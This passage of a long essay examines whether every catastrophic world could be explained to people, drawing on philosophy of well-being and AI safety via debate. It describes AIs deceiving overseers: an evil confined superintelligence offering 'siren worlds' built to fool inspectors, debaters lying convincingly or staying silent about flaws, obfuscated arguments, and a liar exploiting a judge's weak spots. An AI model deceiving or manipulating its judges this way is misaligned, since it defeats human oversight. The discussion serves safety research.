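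A dialogue can verify more than a written proof can. In the early 1990s, researchers proved that a checker with limited time can verify any PSPACE claim by putting random questions to a powerful but untrusted prover. In theory, a debate between two expert players can settle a similar range of claims. They only have to follow the line of play they disagree about, which takes 100 moves instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

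A reader suggested to Demski that the hypothesis could be studied in these terms: the explanation of a hellworld should be a polynomial proof, or at least a polynomial dialogue, which would put its badness within PSPACE. Demski answered that this made him pessimistic about the hypothesis, because people given enough time for philosophical reflection might well point to features of worlds that matter a great deal and lie outside PSPACE. The reader had also considered logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. It is guaranteed to do well in the long run, but the hellworld might arrive before then.

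These classes describe how difficulty grows, so they can't show that any particular world is too hard to check. But someone who wanted to hide a catastrophe could choose a hard case. Suppose a program will simulate happy people for 2¹⁰⁰ steps and then torture them forever, and nobody can predict this faster than by running it. "This program ends in torture" is a clear and complete explanation of what is wrong. People who trusted the adviser wouldn't need to check it, but the adviser would first have to run the program to find out. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take about forty thousand years. If the simulation ran at the same speed, the adviser would discover the torture only as it began.

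### Values about things that may not exist

An adviser may also lack the concepts that people use to express their values. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values depend on the latent variables in people's own models of the world. Latent variables are things that people infer from what they see and hear rather than observe directly, such as trees or other people's happiness. For example, someone who hopes that a person missing for ten years is living happily wants that person to be happy, whether or not any news ever arrives.

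An AI that learns from people's reactions can be wrong about what they value. In Wentworth's example, an AI asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They give low ranks to worlds where they notice mass graves on the news, but miss genocides that don't appear in the pictures. The AI infers that people prefer genocides to go unreported. This violation would be very easy to explain, but the AI hasn't learned that it should mention it.

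Some latent variables may correspond to nothing. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy the wish. Demski imagines people who base honesty, diligence and the ban on killing relatives on keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned there were no ghosts, they wouldn't know how to live and wouldn't trust their first reactions to the news. An adviser can't tell them whether a world without the old rites violates their values until it is settled what those values become. The adviser could explain this difficulty, so such a world is an undecided case, not an indescribable hellworld.

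Demski's example of depression is more troubling, because depression is real. He says many psychologists think it is a set of conditions that reinforce each other, with no single hidden cause. Suppose people could understand depression only as one thing, while an AI saw every link between the conditions but had no concept of depression. The AI might watch depression spread to everyone on Earth and report only billions of changes in sleep, appetite and concentration. People could not tell from any of these reports what had happened, even though they were all true.

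Wentworth has suggested translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski worries that there may be no good translation, and suggests that people can instead trust a model they don't share. He imagines a psychiatrist who won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. People might reasonably trust her judgement of who is depressed over their own. An AI could earn similar trust if people believed that its model tracked what they cared about. It could then warn them that everyone was becoming depressed, even if nobody could follow how it knew. This warning would be a summary in Armstrong's sense, though people would be relying on the AI for most of it.

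### Does it help to consider only the worst worlds?

The hypothesis has a strong form, which covers every violation, and a weak form, which covers only sufficiently bad ones. Demski notes that the weak form would guarantee only that people avoid sufficiently bad options. If d is a margin greater than zero, the two forms are:

- Strong: if V_P(w) < t_P, someone can explain why w is bad.
- Weak: if V_P(w) < t_P − d, someone can explain why w is bad.

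With a threshold of −50 and a margin of 20, the weak form covers hidden torture at −95 but not the conditioned society at −51.2.

The weak form works much better for worlds that people find hard to judge. Steiner argues that a world can be only so hellish if people still doubt whether it is bad after thinking it through. Similarly, when someone struggles to choose between two jobs, neither is usually much better than the other. He adds that a preference that can't influence any of his choices is weak. This is a good answer to the world with ten thousand trivial faults, because a much worse world would probably thwart something people care about strongly, which the adviser could name. The weak form also helps with art that is only slightly bad and with conflicts between different standards of what counts as an explanation.

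The weak form helps less against the pointers problem. An AI that predicts people's behaviour well will probably have a concept close to agony, so it could report the most obvious horrors. But the people who relied on ghosts have a great deal at stake, and they still can't say what they would want without ghosts. Extreme cases can also involve values that only extrapolation produces, like the value of the cheesecakes. The weak form holds in these cases only if naming the value counts as explaining it.

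Steiner's argument also concerns doubt about values, which is different from doubt about facts. Suppose a sealed computer is either idle or torturing a million people, and the two remain equally likely after any possible inspection. If the torture is happening, the doubt doesn't make it any milder. Silent pain is no easier to detect when it is worse, and a program that starts torturing people after 2¹⁰⁰ steps is no easier to predict if it will have more victims. An AI trying to create a hellworld would have the most reason to hide the parts people would object to most.

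## To whom a violation must be explainable

Armstrong writes of describing a world to "us", which could mean people alive now, the people who would live in that world, or idealised versions of either group who know more and think better. A world can also be terrible for infants and animals, who can't follow an explanation. Here, an explanation of what is wrong with a world succeeds with an audience if they can understand it and it appeals to something they value. By this definition, the verdicts on the conditioned society and the unfamiliar world depend heavily on the audience.

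| Audience | Contented conditioning | The unfamiliar world |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | They object at once | They object at once |
| The inhabitants | They see nothing wrong | They see nothing wrong |
| Idealised people of today | They dislike it but disagree about how bad it is | They approve |
| Idealised inhabitants | Depends on whether idealising them restores the wishes that conditioning removed | They probably approve |
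| Those who can't follow | Depends on who speaks for them | Depends on who speaks for them |

If an explanation only has to succeed with one audience, both worlds are violations, because people alive now object to both. Neither is a violation if the explanation has to succeed with every audience, because the inhabitants object to neither world. Of the audiences in the table, only idealised people of today clearly distinguish the two worlds, but under the invented scores for extrapolation, even they don't put the conditioned society below the threshold.

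### Inhabitants who have no complaint

Political philosophers have described a milder, real-life version of the conditioned society. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* defines adaptive preferences as those that people form in response to their circumstances, typically by scaling back their desires to what is probable or at least possible. The social theorist Jon Elster illustrates them with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He objects that such preferences aren't autonomous. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry more that people who have gone without something for long enough may stop wanting it, so a survey of their satisfaction won't show that they lack it.

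Huxley's citizens are healthy, comfortable and well fed, so Sen and Nussbaum's worry doesn't fit them very well. To call them deprived, a critic needs an account of what they lack that doesn't rely on what they want. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) proposes a list of central human capabilities as such an account, and argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. With a list that included the chance to form one's own plans, a critic could condemn the conditioned society whatever its members felt about it. But such a list is itself a way of establishing human values, and somebody has to defend it.

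Elster's charge fits much better. The fox at least changed his own mind, whereas someone else designed the desires of Huxley's citizens to match what their society would offer them. But upbringing shapes everyone's desires, including those of people in the unfamiliar world and of people today who find that world repellent. Elster contrasts sour grapes with character planning, in which people deliberately reshape their own desires. An observer could look for something similar in the two worlds. If people in the unfamiliar world can read about other ways of life, argue about them and leave, and still prefer their own, their approval means more than that of citizens whose society would recondition anyone who had doubts.

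Even so, anyone who overrides the inhabitants' judgement needs a justification. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009) discusses young people who had rejected higher education, and calls adaptive preferences both a central justification and a continuing problem for Sen and Nussbaum's approach. A teenager who turns down university may have settled for what seemed possible, or may simply want to start work. If an adviser treats every refusal as adaptation, nothing the teenager says can count as evidence against the adviser's view, and an AI that reasoned this way could overrule any contented population. Adapting can also be sensible, as when a man of fifty stops longing to be a concert pianist. Breakey notes that few commentators would disregard adaptive preferences altogether.

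It also matters whether the society already exists. A rescuer who undid the conditioning in an existing society would take away everything its citizens enjoy and choose their desires for them a second time. Deciding not to create such a society overrides nobody's judgement, because its citizens don't exist yet. Most of the decisions that a definition of catastrophe has to guide are about whether to create such a society, so the fact that its inhabitants wouldn't complain is a weak reason to create it.

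### What a better-informed self would want

The philosopher Peter Railton held in 1986 that whatever is good for a person must be something he would find at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and aware. He thought a theory would alienate a person from his own good if it allowed that good to have no appeal for him even under those conditions. By this standard, an explanation may fail with the actual person, provided it would succeed if he were rational and aware.

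*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) traces how philosophers arrived at Railton's theory. The simplest view is that something is good for me if I desire it, but I may desire a drug without knowing its long-term effects. A better view is that something is good for me if I would desire it with full information. But an uneducated labourer's fully informed self might have learned mathematics and love proving hard theorems, which has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well. Railton therefore asks what my fully informed self would want *my actual self* to want. In his example, Lonnie is unwell and craves milk. An informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help, and would want the actual Lonnie to want those.

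If we apply this theory to a citizen of the conditioned society, we could easily end up approving of the conditioning. A fully informed citizen might come to love freedom but still advise their uninformed self to carry on as before, because that self would get no more from freedom than the labourer would get from theorems.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, attacks the ideal of a bird's-eye view of all one's possible lives. One of her two main arguments, as Norlin (1995) sets them out in a review, is that people may not care what their ideal adviser wants for them. A tactless woman's adviser must feel for her friends to grasp how much she hurts them, but if the woman herself has no empathy, she may be unmoved by the adviser's wish that she were kinder. Norlin compares her to a chocolate-hater who has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed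 self wants her to.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, turns a similar point into a dilemma. David is miserable in a foreign city and doesn't know about a music festival nearby. If he already loves music, the advice to go matters to him, but only because of his present state of mind, and Railton wanted value to be independent of that. If he would come to love music only under ideal conditions, it is unclear why the actual David, who feels nothing for music, has any reason to go.

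These criticisms assume that something can be good for a person only if that person could care about it. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments Rosati gives for this assumption and claims that none succeeds. If he is right, conditioning could be bad for Huxley's citizens even if no explanation would make them care. A critic of the society would then have a reply to its contented members, but could no longer tie a person's good closely to what someone could explain to that person.

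Rosati also argues that the ideal adviser is incoherent. Someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is choosing what sort of person to become, whereas a choice between two flavours of ice cream leaves their tastes unchanged. It takes a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully, so an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything, not to one who knows everything the person is capable of knowing.

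Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach unworkable. The writer Gwern's summary of his argument, *Against utilitarianism*, describes two ways an adviser could know many lives from the inside. A "serial" adviser lives them one after another, but memories of earlier lives will affect how the adviser experiences later ones. An "amnesia" adviser forgets each life before starting the next, but may then have conflicting verdicts and no further standpoint from which to choose between them.

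Gwern thinks that Sobel demands too much by requiring an adviser who never errs, since almost any agent following any ethical system can make mistakes. One reader objected more bluntly that if Alice spends her only day of life reading a good book and Bob spends his being beaten up by angry baboons, anyone can see whose life is better. The reply was that anyone can also see that a program consisting of the word "halt" will halt, but this doesn't give us a general method for predicting whether programs halt (no such method exists). Both points seem right. Hidden torture is an easy case, like Bob's day, while the unfamiliar world is much more like a program whose halting is hard to predict. Another reader suggested that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may not be comparable. In that case, even one person's idealised selves can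 fail to reach a verdict on a world.

Shemmer's solution is to restrict an ideal self's advice to what it could in principle justify to the actual person, or at least to someone that person could reasonably trust. Otherwise, Shemmer says, it is an imposition rather than advice. Suppose my fully informed self has converted to a religion, and the information permits the conversion without requiring it. He may want me to convert too, but I have no reason to. If I am about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin, he can easily justify telling me not to, because I want to stay alive.

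This restriction is close to Armstrong's requirement, applied to one person's good, and it shows that such a requirement can have counterintuitive results. Suppose I have only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and my informed self has tried vanilla and much prefers it. Shemmer argues that my informed self can't justify recommending vanilla to me, because nothing I already want connects me to it. He rejects the obvious reply, that I want pleasure, because theories of this type are supposed to explain what pleasure and well-being are. Most people would still say vanilla would be better for me, and Shemmer accepts that his version clashes with ordinary ideas of well-being.

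The unfamiliar world could have merits of either sort. If nobody there gets cancer, an adviser can justify choosing it the same way one justifies putting down the petrol. But if its main attraction is a kind of delight no human has ever felt, Shemmer's restriction rules out recommending it, and people would have to turn it down.

### What nobody can assess beforehand

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagines that all your friends have become vampires and love it. They drink only the blood of farm animals, they feel that life has a purpose, and they urge you to join them. When you ask what it's like, they say you have to be a vampire to know. Paul argues that you can't choose rationally by comparing what the two lives would be like, because you can't know what a vampire's life is like until you are one. Your friends' testimony is also suspect, since they now have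 vampires' preferences.

Real choices can have the same structure. Nobody can tell whether they will like durian, a strong-smelling fruit, until they have tried it. The stakes are much higher for someone deaf from birth who is considering a cochlear implant, or for a couple deciding whether to have their first child. These experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise, and they can also change what people want.

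Happy inhabitants of the unfamiliar world and happy citizens of the conditioned society are in the same position as the vampire friends. Both groups would warmly recommend their way of life and might add that outsiders can't understand it, so we can't tell from their enthusiasm which of the two worlds people should avoid.

Cath, in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, replies to Paul that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees. Someone who has eaten a lot of strong cheese has some idea of what durian tastes like. A rough idea is often enough to rule out a catastrophe, since nobody has to be tortured for a year to know that it would be terrible.

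Paul allows that people can decide on impersonal evidence, such as how most others respond to having children, but she finds this unsatisfying because the decision is about one's own life. That complaint is weaker when someone is choosing a future for billions of people, because planners have to use impersonal evidence anyway. She suggests choosing according to whether one wants to discover who one will become. A person may reasonably take that gamble for themselves, but it is much harder to justify taking it on behalf of everyone else, especially if the choice can't be reversed.

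### Those who cannot follow an explanation

If a violation had to be explainable to its victims, nothing anyone did to a newborn would count as one. *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality* (Elmore, 2021) describes a similar problem for T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, which ties wronging someone to what one could justify to them. On this theory, people wrong others when they treat them in ways allowed only by principles that someone could reasonably reject. This standard makes sense only for beings who can weigh reasons, which infants and animals can't do.

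Scanlon's remedy is to let trustees reject principles on behalf of those who can't. He uses it for infants, who will normally learn to weigh reasons, and for people with severe mental disabilities, because they are born to humans. He allows that someone could extend it to animals but doesn't do so himself. He thinks that an animal's pain is bad and that causing it without justification is wrong in a broad sense, but that doing so doesn't wrong the animal.

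The philosopher Matthew Talbert objects that if being biologically human is enough, whatever a person's capacities, the theory favours one species after all. Elmore agrees. He argues that someone who kicks a loyal dog does more than cause pain, because the dog has come to expect affection. He also thinks it is arbitrary to owe this to dogs but not to pigs, which are about as intelligent and might have become pets if history had gone differently.

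Trustees can reject the conditioned society even if its inhabitants accept it. In Huxley's novel, the hatcheries deprive the embryos of the lowest caste of oxygen so that the adults will never think much. These people have no complaint and couldn't understand one, but a trustee who spoke for them could reject any principle that allowed others to stunt embryos to produce a contented workforce. Members of the higher castes can reason, so they wouldn't obviously get a trustee. But Talbert observes that Scanlon's theory already depends on what ordinary adults could reject if they were thoughtful enough, which in effect makes everyone their own trustee. For the higher castes, this raises the disputes about idealised selves again.

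A trustee also needs some idea of what is good for the being they represent. This is easy to judge for an animal in agony, so trustees would object to hidden torture on behalf of victims who can't speak. It is much harder to judge for a baby born into the unfamiliar world, because a trustee from the present would probably protest at the baby's upbringing, while one who grew up there would see nothing wrong with it.

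Armstrong asks whether anyone can explain what is wrong with a world, whereas Scanlon asks whether those who impose something on others can justify it to them. The difference matters most for a world too complicated for anyone to explain its faults or its merits. Such a world would not count as a violation under Armstrong's requirement, but on Scanlon's approach nobody could justify imposing it.

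### When the explanation changes the listener

Armstrong asked a sceptical reader to imagine a ten-year lecture. The reader answered that it would mainly affect instrumental values, the things people want as a means to something else. The reader thought this would be harmless, because learning that clear liquids cure a stomach complaint doesn't change anyone's deeper aims. Armstrong doubted that deeper aims are so fixed.

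A lecture can do both things at once. Suppose that a woman judges the unfamiliar world by two equally weighted concerns, companionship and whether its customs disgust her. She believes that people there are lonely, so at first she gives it

0.5 × (−80) + 0.5 × (−50) = −65.

The lecturer shows her that they are very close to one another, which raises the score for companionship to +80 and the total to +15. Over the years, the customs stop disgusting her and begin to please her. The score for customs rises from −50 to +40, and the total reaches +60.

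Only the later change is suspicious. When the total reached +15, the world was already well above the threshold of −50, and her values hadn't changed. To judge whether a world is a violation, an adviser can therefore first check the score people would give it once they had the facts but before their values began to shift. If that score is still below the threshold, the case for the world depends entirely on the change in values, and people need to know whether that change is legitimate.

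A change in someone's values isn't legitimate just because the facts used to produce it were true. Murphy (1999) quotes the philosopher Richard Brandt's proposal that a desire is rational if it would survive, or arise from, clear and repeated confrontation with established facts. But a lecturer who has ten years can choose which facts to repeat and in what order. If the same facts in a different order would have left the woman disgusted, the lecturer's choices did more to change her mind than the facts did.

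Her approval afterwards proves little either, because Huxley's citizens approve of their conditioning. A wish to change in this way beforehand is better evidence. For example, she might have thought of herself as squeamish and wished she weren't. Rosati objects that full-information theories identify people with their current motives, although people can hold ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals can count among a person's motives. On either view, a change that brings someone closer to an ideal she already had is easier to defend than one that gives her a new ideal.

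This standard can't cover everything, since people sometimes come to care about things they had never considered. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether someone whose preferences will change after a decision should go only by the preferences held before it. Someone who always did so could never justify a choice by what it would teach them to value. But if later preferences count however they came about, conditioning is justified whenever it makes people approve of it. A reasonable compromise is to count later preferences only if people arrived at them while they could still hear objections and turn back. An upbringing in Huxley's hatcheries couldn't meet that condition, but ten years of lectures could if the woman was free to walk out.

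### Part of a violation, or evidence of one?

Someone might hold that a world violates human values *only if* an explanation of why it is bad would succeed with a certain audience. Explainability is then part of what a violation is. If the audience consists of actual people, this view absurdly implies that anyone could turn a violation into an acceptable world by conditioning its inhabitants or making them too dull to follow the explanation. An idealised audience avoids this problem, since making the actual inhabitants duller doesn't change what their idealised selves would understand, but nobody can consult such an audience.

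Alternatively, an explanation that succeeds or fails with actual people may only be evidence, whose strength depends on who they are. Suppose that one plan in five leads to a violation. When an honest adviser describes the drawbacks of each plan to people today, they object to 90 per cent of the violations, but also to 30 per cent of the acceptable worlds because these are merely strange. If they don't object to a plan, the chance that it leads to a violation is

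(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 3.4 per cent.

If they object, the chance is 43 per cent, so an objection is a good reason to look more closely but is far from conclusive.

Now suppose that the adviser predicts instead how each world's own inhabitants would respond. Because many of the bad plans involve conditioning, the inhabitants would object to only 5 per cent of the violations, and never to an acceptable world. If they have no objection, the chance of a violation is

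(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 1) = 19 per cent,

which is barely lower than the 20 per cent that people started with. If explainability to the inhabitants were part of the definition of a violation, the same lack of objections would bring the chance down to zero.

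## Using objections and debate to screen out terrible worlds

If an honest adviser's descriptions lead people to object to 90 per cent of violations, the adviser helps a great deal when people are choosing among five plans. The adviser helps much less when an AI searches an enormous number of possible worlds for the one people like best, because such a search picks out the violations that nobody objects to.

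### Siren worlds

Armstrong described this danger in 2014. He imagined an evil superintelligence confined so tightly that it can only design future worlds and show them for inspection. If the inspectors approve a design, it comes about exactly as shown. The AI's best strategy is to offer a siren world, a terrible world optimised to look good to human judges.

Armstrong thought he would fall for such a world himself. At first it might look complicated, wrong and rather frightening, with a hint of something more. As he looked further, it would seem to confirm his half-formed ideas about what makes life worthwhile, and he would take every doubt as more proof that the AI understood him well. The suffering would be too complex for any human mind to grasp. Inspectors can apply all their values and every clever check they can think of, but these are far simpler than a universe, so there is plenty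 of room to hide things.

The evil AI isn't essential to the argument. If siren worlds are possible, a large enough search will come across them even if nobody designed them. Armstrong gave a reader some illustrative figures, in which one random world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren world. A search of 10¹¹⁰ worlds can then expect to find

- 10¹¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁰ acceptable worlds;
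- 10¹¹⁰ × 10⁻¹²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ siren worlds.

A search of 10¹¹⁰ worlds will almost certainly find billions of acceptable worlds, and it has one chance in ten billion of finding a siren world. On average, a search of 10¹²² worlds will find a hundred siren worlds, and people who then choose whichever world looks best will choose one of them. Armstrong suggested stopping at 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds, which is enough to find ten or a hundred acceptable ones.

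The reader doubted that the best-looking worlds would be any worse than others that pass inspection. Looking good and being good might be unrelated among those worlds, in which case the best-looking one would be no worse than average. Armstrong replied by imagining a contest between two superintelligences. One looks after people who are independently happy, and doesn't coerce them. The other controls human-like puppets, which it can make do anything and appear to feel anything. If both superintelligences know what scale an outside observer will use to compare the two populations, the puppets can score higher on any scale, because truly happy people don't spend their lives displaying their happiness to a possible observer. This is a good reason to expect the worlds at the very top of the ranking to be bad, but not to distrust every world that looks good.

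One remedy is to search less hard. If only acceptable worlds and siren worlds pass inspection, and people draw worlds at random and take the first that passes, the chance that it is a siren world is about 10⁻¹²⁰/10⁻¹⁰⁰, or one in 10²⁰. Another remedy is to consider only the futures that follow from, say, 25 yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million worlds. Armstrong adds the condition that none of the decisions may switch on an AI that is trying to pass inspection. An AI trained to win people's approval may be trying to do so, and it doesn't draw its plans at random.

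A more obvious remedy is to improve the inspection by having someone point out hidden flaws. Suppose this exposes all but one siren world in a million, so that one random world in 10¹²⁶ is a siren world that still passes. A search of 10¹²² worlds would then turn up only 0.0001 of these on average, but a search of 10¹³⁰ would turn up ten thousand. If people want to search without limit, they need objections that expose every siren world.

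### Objections to objections

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski starts from the "no indescribable hellworld" hypothesis, which says that every violation of human values has a defeater. Judges with a reliable supply of defeaters could reject every siren world. But an AI trained only to raise objections wouldn't be reliable, because it would learn to talk judges out of good plans as well as bad ones. Demski therefore adds the assumption that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own, and so does every bad reply to that one. He thinks an indescribably bad argument is as hard to make sense of as an indescribably bad world.

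Suppose an AI proposes a plan that leads to a siren world. The first assumption implies that a rival AI can explain what is wrong with the plan. If the proposer defends it with a false argument, the second assumption implies that the rival can explain what is wrong with the defence, and so on for as long as the proposer keeps lying. If the proposer eventually runs out of convincing lies, or finds no advantage in lying, the judges reject the plan. The judges only have to react to particular explanations, such as "hidden computers are torturing a trillion people," so they never have to define human values.

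These assumptions concern which explanations exist, so they don't guarantee that a rival will find one or will want to give it. To make honesty pay, Demski proposes a game in which two AIs take turns and a human judges each contribution on the assumption that nobody will refute it:

- A player who convincingly defeats the previous argument gets +1.
- The player whose argument has just been defeated gets −2.
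- A player who concedes, or says something unconvincing, gets 0 for that turn.

In his example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second replies that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and should instead bring doughnuts to work and be popular. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gets +1 and the first gets −2. The first then says that a friend would take the kitten, and that people at work are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The judge agrees, so the first AI gets +1 and the second gets −2. The second then concedes, and both finish on −1.

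Let c be the chance that an objection convinces the judge, and r the chance that the other player then convincingly refutes it. The expected gain from objecting is

c − 2r,

so a player should object only if c is more than twice r. Suppose a true objection to a lie has c = 0.9 and r = 0.2, while a false objection to the truth has c = 0.6 and r = 0.5. The true objection gains 0.5 on average and the false one loses 0.4, so honesty pays. But some lies are much easier to tell than others. If exposing a certain lie takes a long and technical explanation, c may be only 0.4 and r may be 0.3, and the honest player does better to keep quiet.

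The penalty is 2 because a debate may stop at any point, which gives somebody the last word. Let h be the chance that it stops after a given turn, and suppose a player makes a false objection that the judge will believe but the opponent is certain to refute if the debate continues. With a penalty of only 1, the player expects to gain

1 − (1 − h) = h.

This is always positive, so a player with nothing honest left to say should lie. With a penalty of 2, the expected gain is 1 − 2(1 − h) = 2h − 1, which is negative when the debate is more likely to continue than to stop. If h is 0.1, a player who makes a false objection gains 0.1 on average under the first rule and loses 0.8 under the second.

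Scores also accumulate from turn to turn, so a player who has already told one lie has no extra reason to tell another. If both players are honest, the best response to a good argument is to concede immediately.

### Should debaters have anything to gain together?

Demski's rule gives up the zero-sum structure that many people consider essential to debate, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs by having them play a zero-sum debate game against themselves. Vojtech Kovařík, an AI researcher, argues that changing that structure could make debate useless for exposing flaws.

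Kovařík's example is a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 per cent, but would also create a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. To fill in the figures, let a win be worth +1 and a loss −1, and suppose both sides start with an even chance, so staying quiet is worth 0. If the debater speaks, the judge is confused in 10 per cent of cases, and the debater wins 55 per cent of the rest. That gives a 49.5 per cent chance of winning and a 40.5 per cent chance of losing. If confusion means a draw, speaking is worth

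0.495 − 0.405 = +0.09.

If confusion counts as a loss for both sides, pointing out the flaw is worth 0.495 − 0.405 − 0.1 = −0.01, so the debater doesn't mention it. The penalty, meant to make the discussion clearer, rewards debaters for staying silent about the flaws that are hardest to explain. Kovařík generalises from this that any departure from fully opposed incentives gives debaters a reason to protect their joint score instead of attacking each other's arguments.

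His general point applies to Demski's game, because each successful objection lowers the two players' combined score by one point. Suppose a proposer offers a siren world and the rival sees what is wrong with it. The rival's objection is sure to convince the judge, but the rival expects the proposer to find a false and convincing reply 60 per cent of the time. The expected score from objecting is then 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, so the rival concedes, both players finish on zero, and the siren world is accepted.

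Rohin Shah raised this problem with Demski, along with a deeper one. If every argument, honest or not, has a convincing reply, then nothing in the game distinguishes honest players from dishonest ones, so no way of scoring their statements could make honesty the only stable way to play. But if convincing lies run out before the debate ends, the honest player gets the last word, and an ordinary zero-sum game rewards honesty too. Demski's rule would therefore matter only in cases between these two.

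Demski conceded that his case for the rule needs "pretty weird assumptions under which debate looks pretty doomed overall". He still preferred to assume that convincing lies always exist but are harder to find during training than honest answers, which is a weaker assumption than Shah's. Lies might be harder to find for a human debater with an afternoon to prepare, but an AI that improves with practice has much longer to find them.

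One of Kovařík's readers pointed out that two AIs with opposite goals can still cooperate in a zero-sum game if they disagree about the facts. Kovařík gave the example of a man who wants to eat what he thinks is chocolate, while his enemy thinks it is poison. Both want him to eat it, so they will cooperate. Kovařík expected copies of the same AI to avoid most of these cases because they would have the same beliefs.

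A zero-sum game has another drawback, so Demski's approach keeps some appeal even after his concession. Once the first player has given the best answer, the second can win only by lying convincingly. If researchers learned to detect lies inside an AI and penalised them, they would be punishing the second player for playing as intended. In Demski's game, that player can concede without losing anything, so the penalty wouldn't interfere with training.

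Both games still depend on the judges. Kovařík would allow debate only on questions where there are strong reasons to trust human judgement, such as the correctness of mathematical proofs. He wouldn't trust himself to judge a debate about how to decide the future of the universe, or even about where to go on holiday. Ruling out the worst worlds is easier, because nearly any judge would accept "everyone dies tonight" as a decisive objection to painless extinction. For the disputed alteration, though, humanity would split evenly over whether the objections or the replies were decisive, so the result would depend on who was judging.

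### Plans that people honestly approve of

Charlie Steiner argued in 2023 that an AI can be honest, in the narrow sense of not trying to deceive anyone, and still produce terrible plans that people approve of. True statements in the right order can convince people of too many things, even if the AI doesn't intend this. A training process that rewards plans for winning approval will select plans that are good at winning it, and these may be bad by other measures of what people value, such as how they behave, what they would think after healthy reflection, or whether they would still approve later.

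Steiner describes two ways an honestly approved plan can go wrong. The simpler one is that people overlook a consequence, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold without thinking about food. The other concerns plans that include a step such as "learn more, then decide what to do next". Steiner compares an AI that keeps modifying its own goals to water flowing downhill. So many rivers run into the Atlantic that nobody could tell where a drop of ocean water started. Similarly, a plan that would lead to the same final goals whatever people had valued at the beginning has lost most of the information about those values, even if every step sounded attractive.

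A rival debater would have helped Midas, because "you won't be able to eat" is short, true and convincing. Steiner's argument is therefore strongest against plans that rely on approval without organised opposition, and he admits that nobody in AI safety proposes quite that. But training a rival to win debates also rewards it for sounding convincing, so its objections could mislead people too. With the drifting AI, the rival would have to persuade people that they should care where the AI ends up, when their discussions with the AI might already have changed what they care about.

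One of Steiner's readers thought the idea of a completely honest AI was incoherent, since any statement can make some of a listener's beliefs more accurate and others less. Suppose an adviser says truthfully, "Nobody on the surface of this planet is in pain." The listener learns something about the surface but may also wrongly conclude that there is no pain inside the computers. To avoid misleading people in ways that matter to them, an adviser has to know what matters to them. Requiring honest objectors therefore relies on some knowledge of human values, though not a complete theory of them. In this example, it would be enough to know that people care about hidden torture.

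Armstrong makes a related point under the heading "Trustworthy debate is FAI complete", where FAI stands for friendly AI. In computer science, a problem is complete for a class if solving it would give a way to solve every other problem in the class. Armstrong thinks that if the AI taking part were corrigible and trustworthy, debate or a devil's advocate could keep people out of hellworlds and presumably help them aim for something much better. But he is very sceptical that anyone can build such an AI, and says that if they could, they would probably have solved the whole problem already.

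Armstrong begins with AIs that people can trust, whereas supporters of debate hope that competition will draw trustworthy answers from AIs that people can't trust. If it can, debate is a step towards solving the problem. If not, the debaters have to be honest from the start, and debate adds much less.

### What happens when an argument is too long to check?

In an early toy experiment on debate from OpenAI, two debaters argued over an image of a handwritten digit, one for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was a simple image-recognition program that saw only six pixels, which the debaters chose. The debater arguing for the false digit won 11.1 per cent of the games.

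When the judge saw six random pixels, its errors had no obvious pattern, but the liar's wins in debates were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. OpenAI thought this pattern might be an artefact of a rule that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. The same thing could still happen with siren worlds, because a judge that is right most of the time can have a few weak spots, and a debater trying to win will aim for them.

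On harder questions, debaters can break a big claim into smaller ones and pursue only the part they disagree about. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one AI writes a long piece of code and another claims that one of its functions gives the wrong answer. They trace the function step by step until they are disagreeing only about which version of a software library is installed, which the judge can settle without understanding the rest of the code.

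A dishonest debater can exploit this method by splitting an easy question into very hard pieces. The honest opponent may know that one piece is false but not which one. This obfuscated arguments problem arose unplanned in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020. Suppose a debater claims that a world contains no suffering minds because each of its 10,000 computers is harmless. One computer is harmful, but the debater has scrambled the programs so thoroughly that nobody can find it. An opponent who must name that computer has one chance in 10,000 of guessing correctly.

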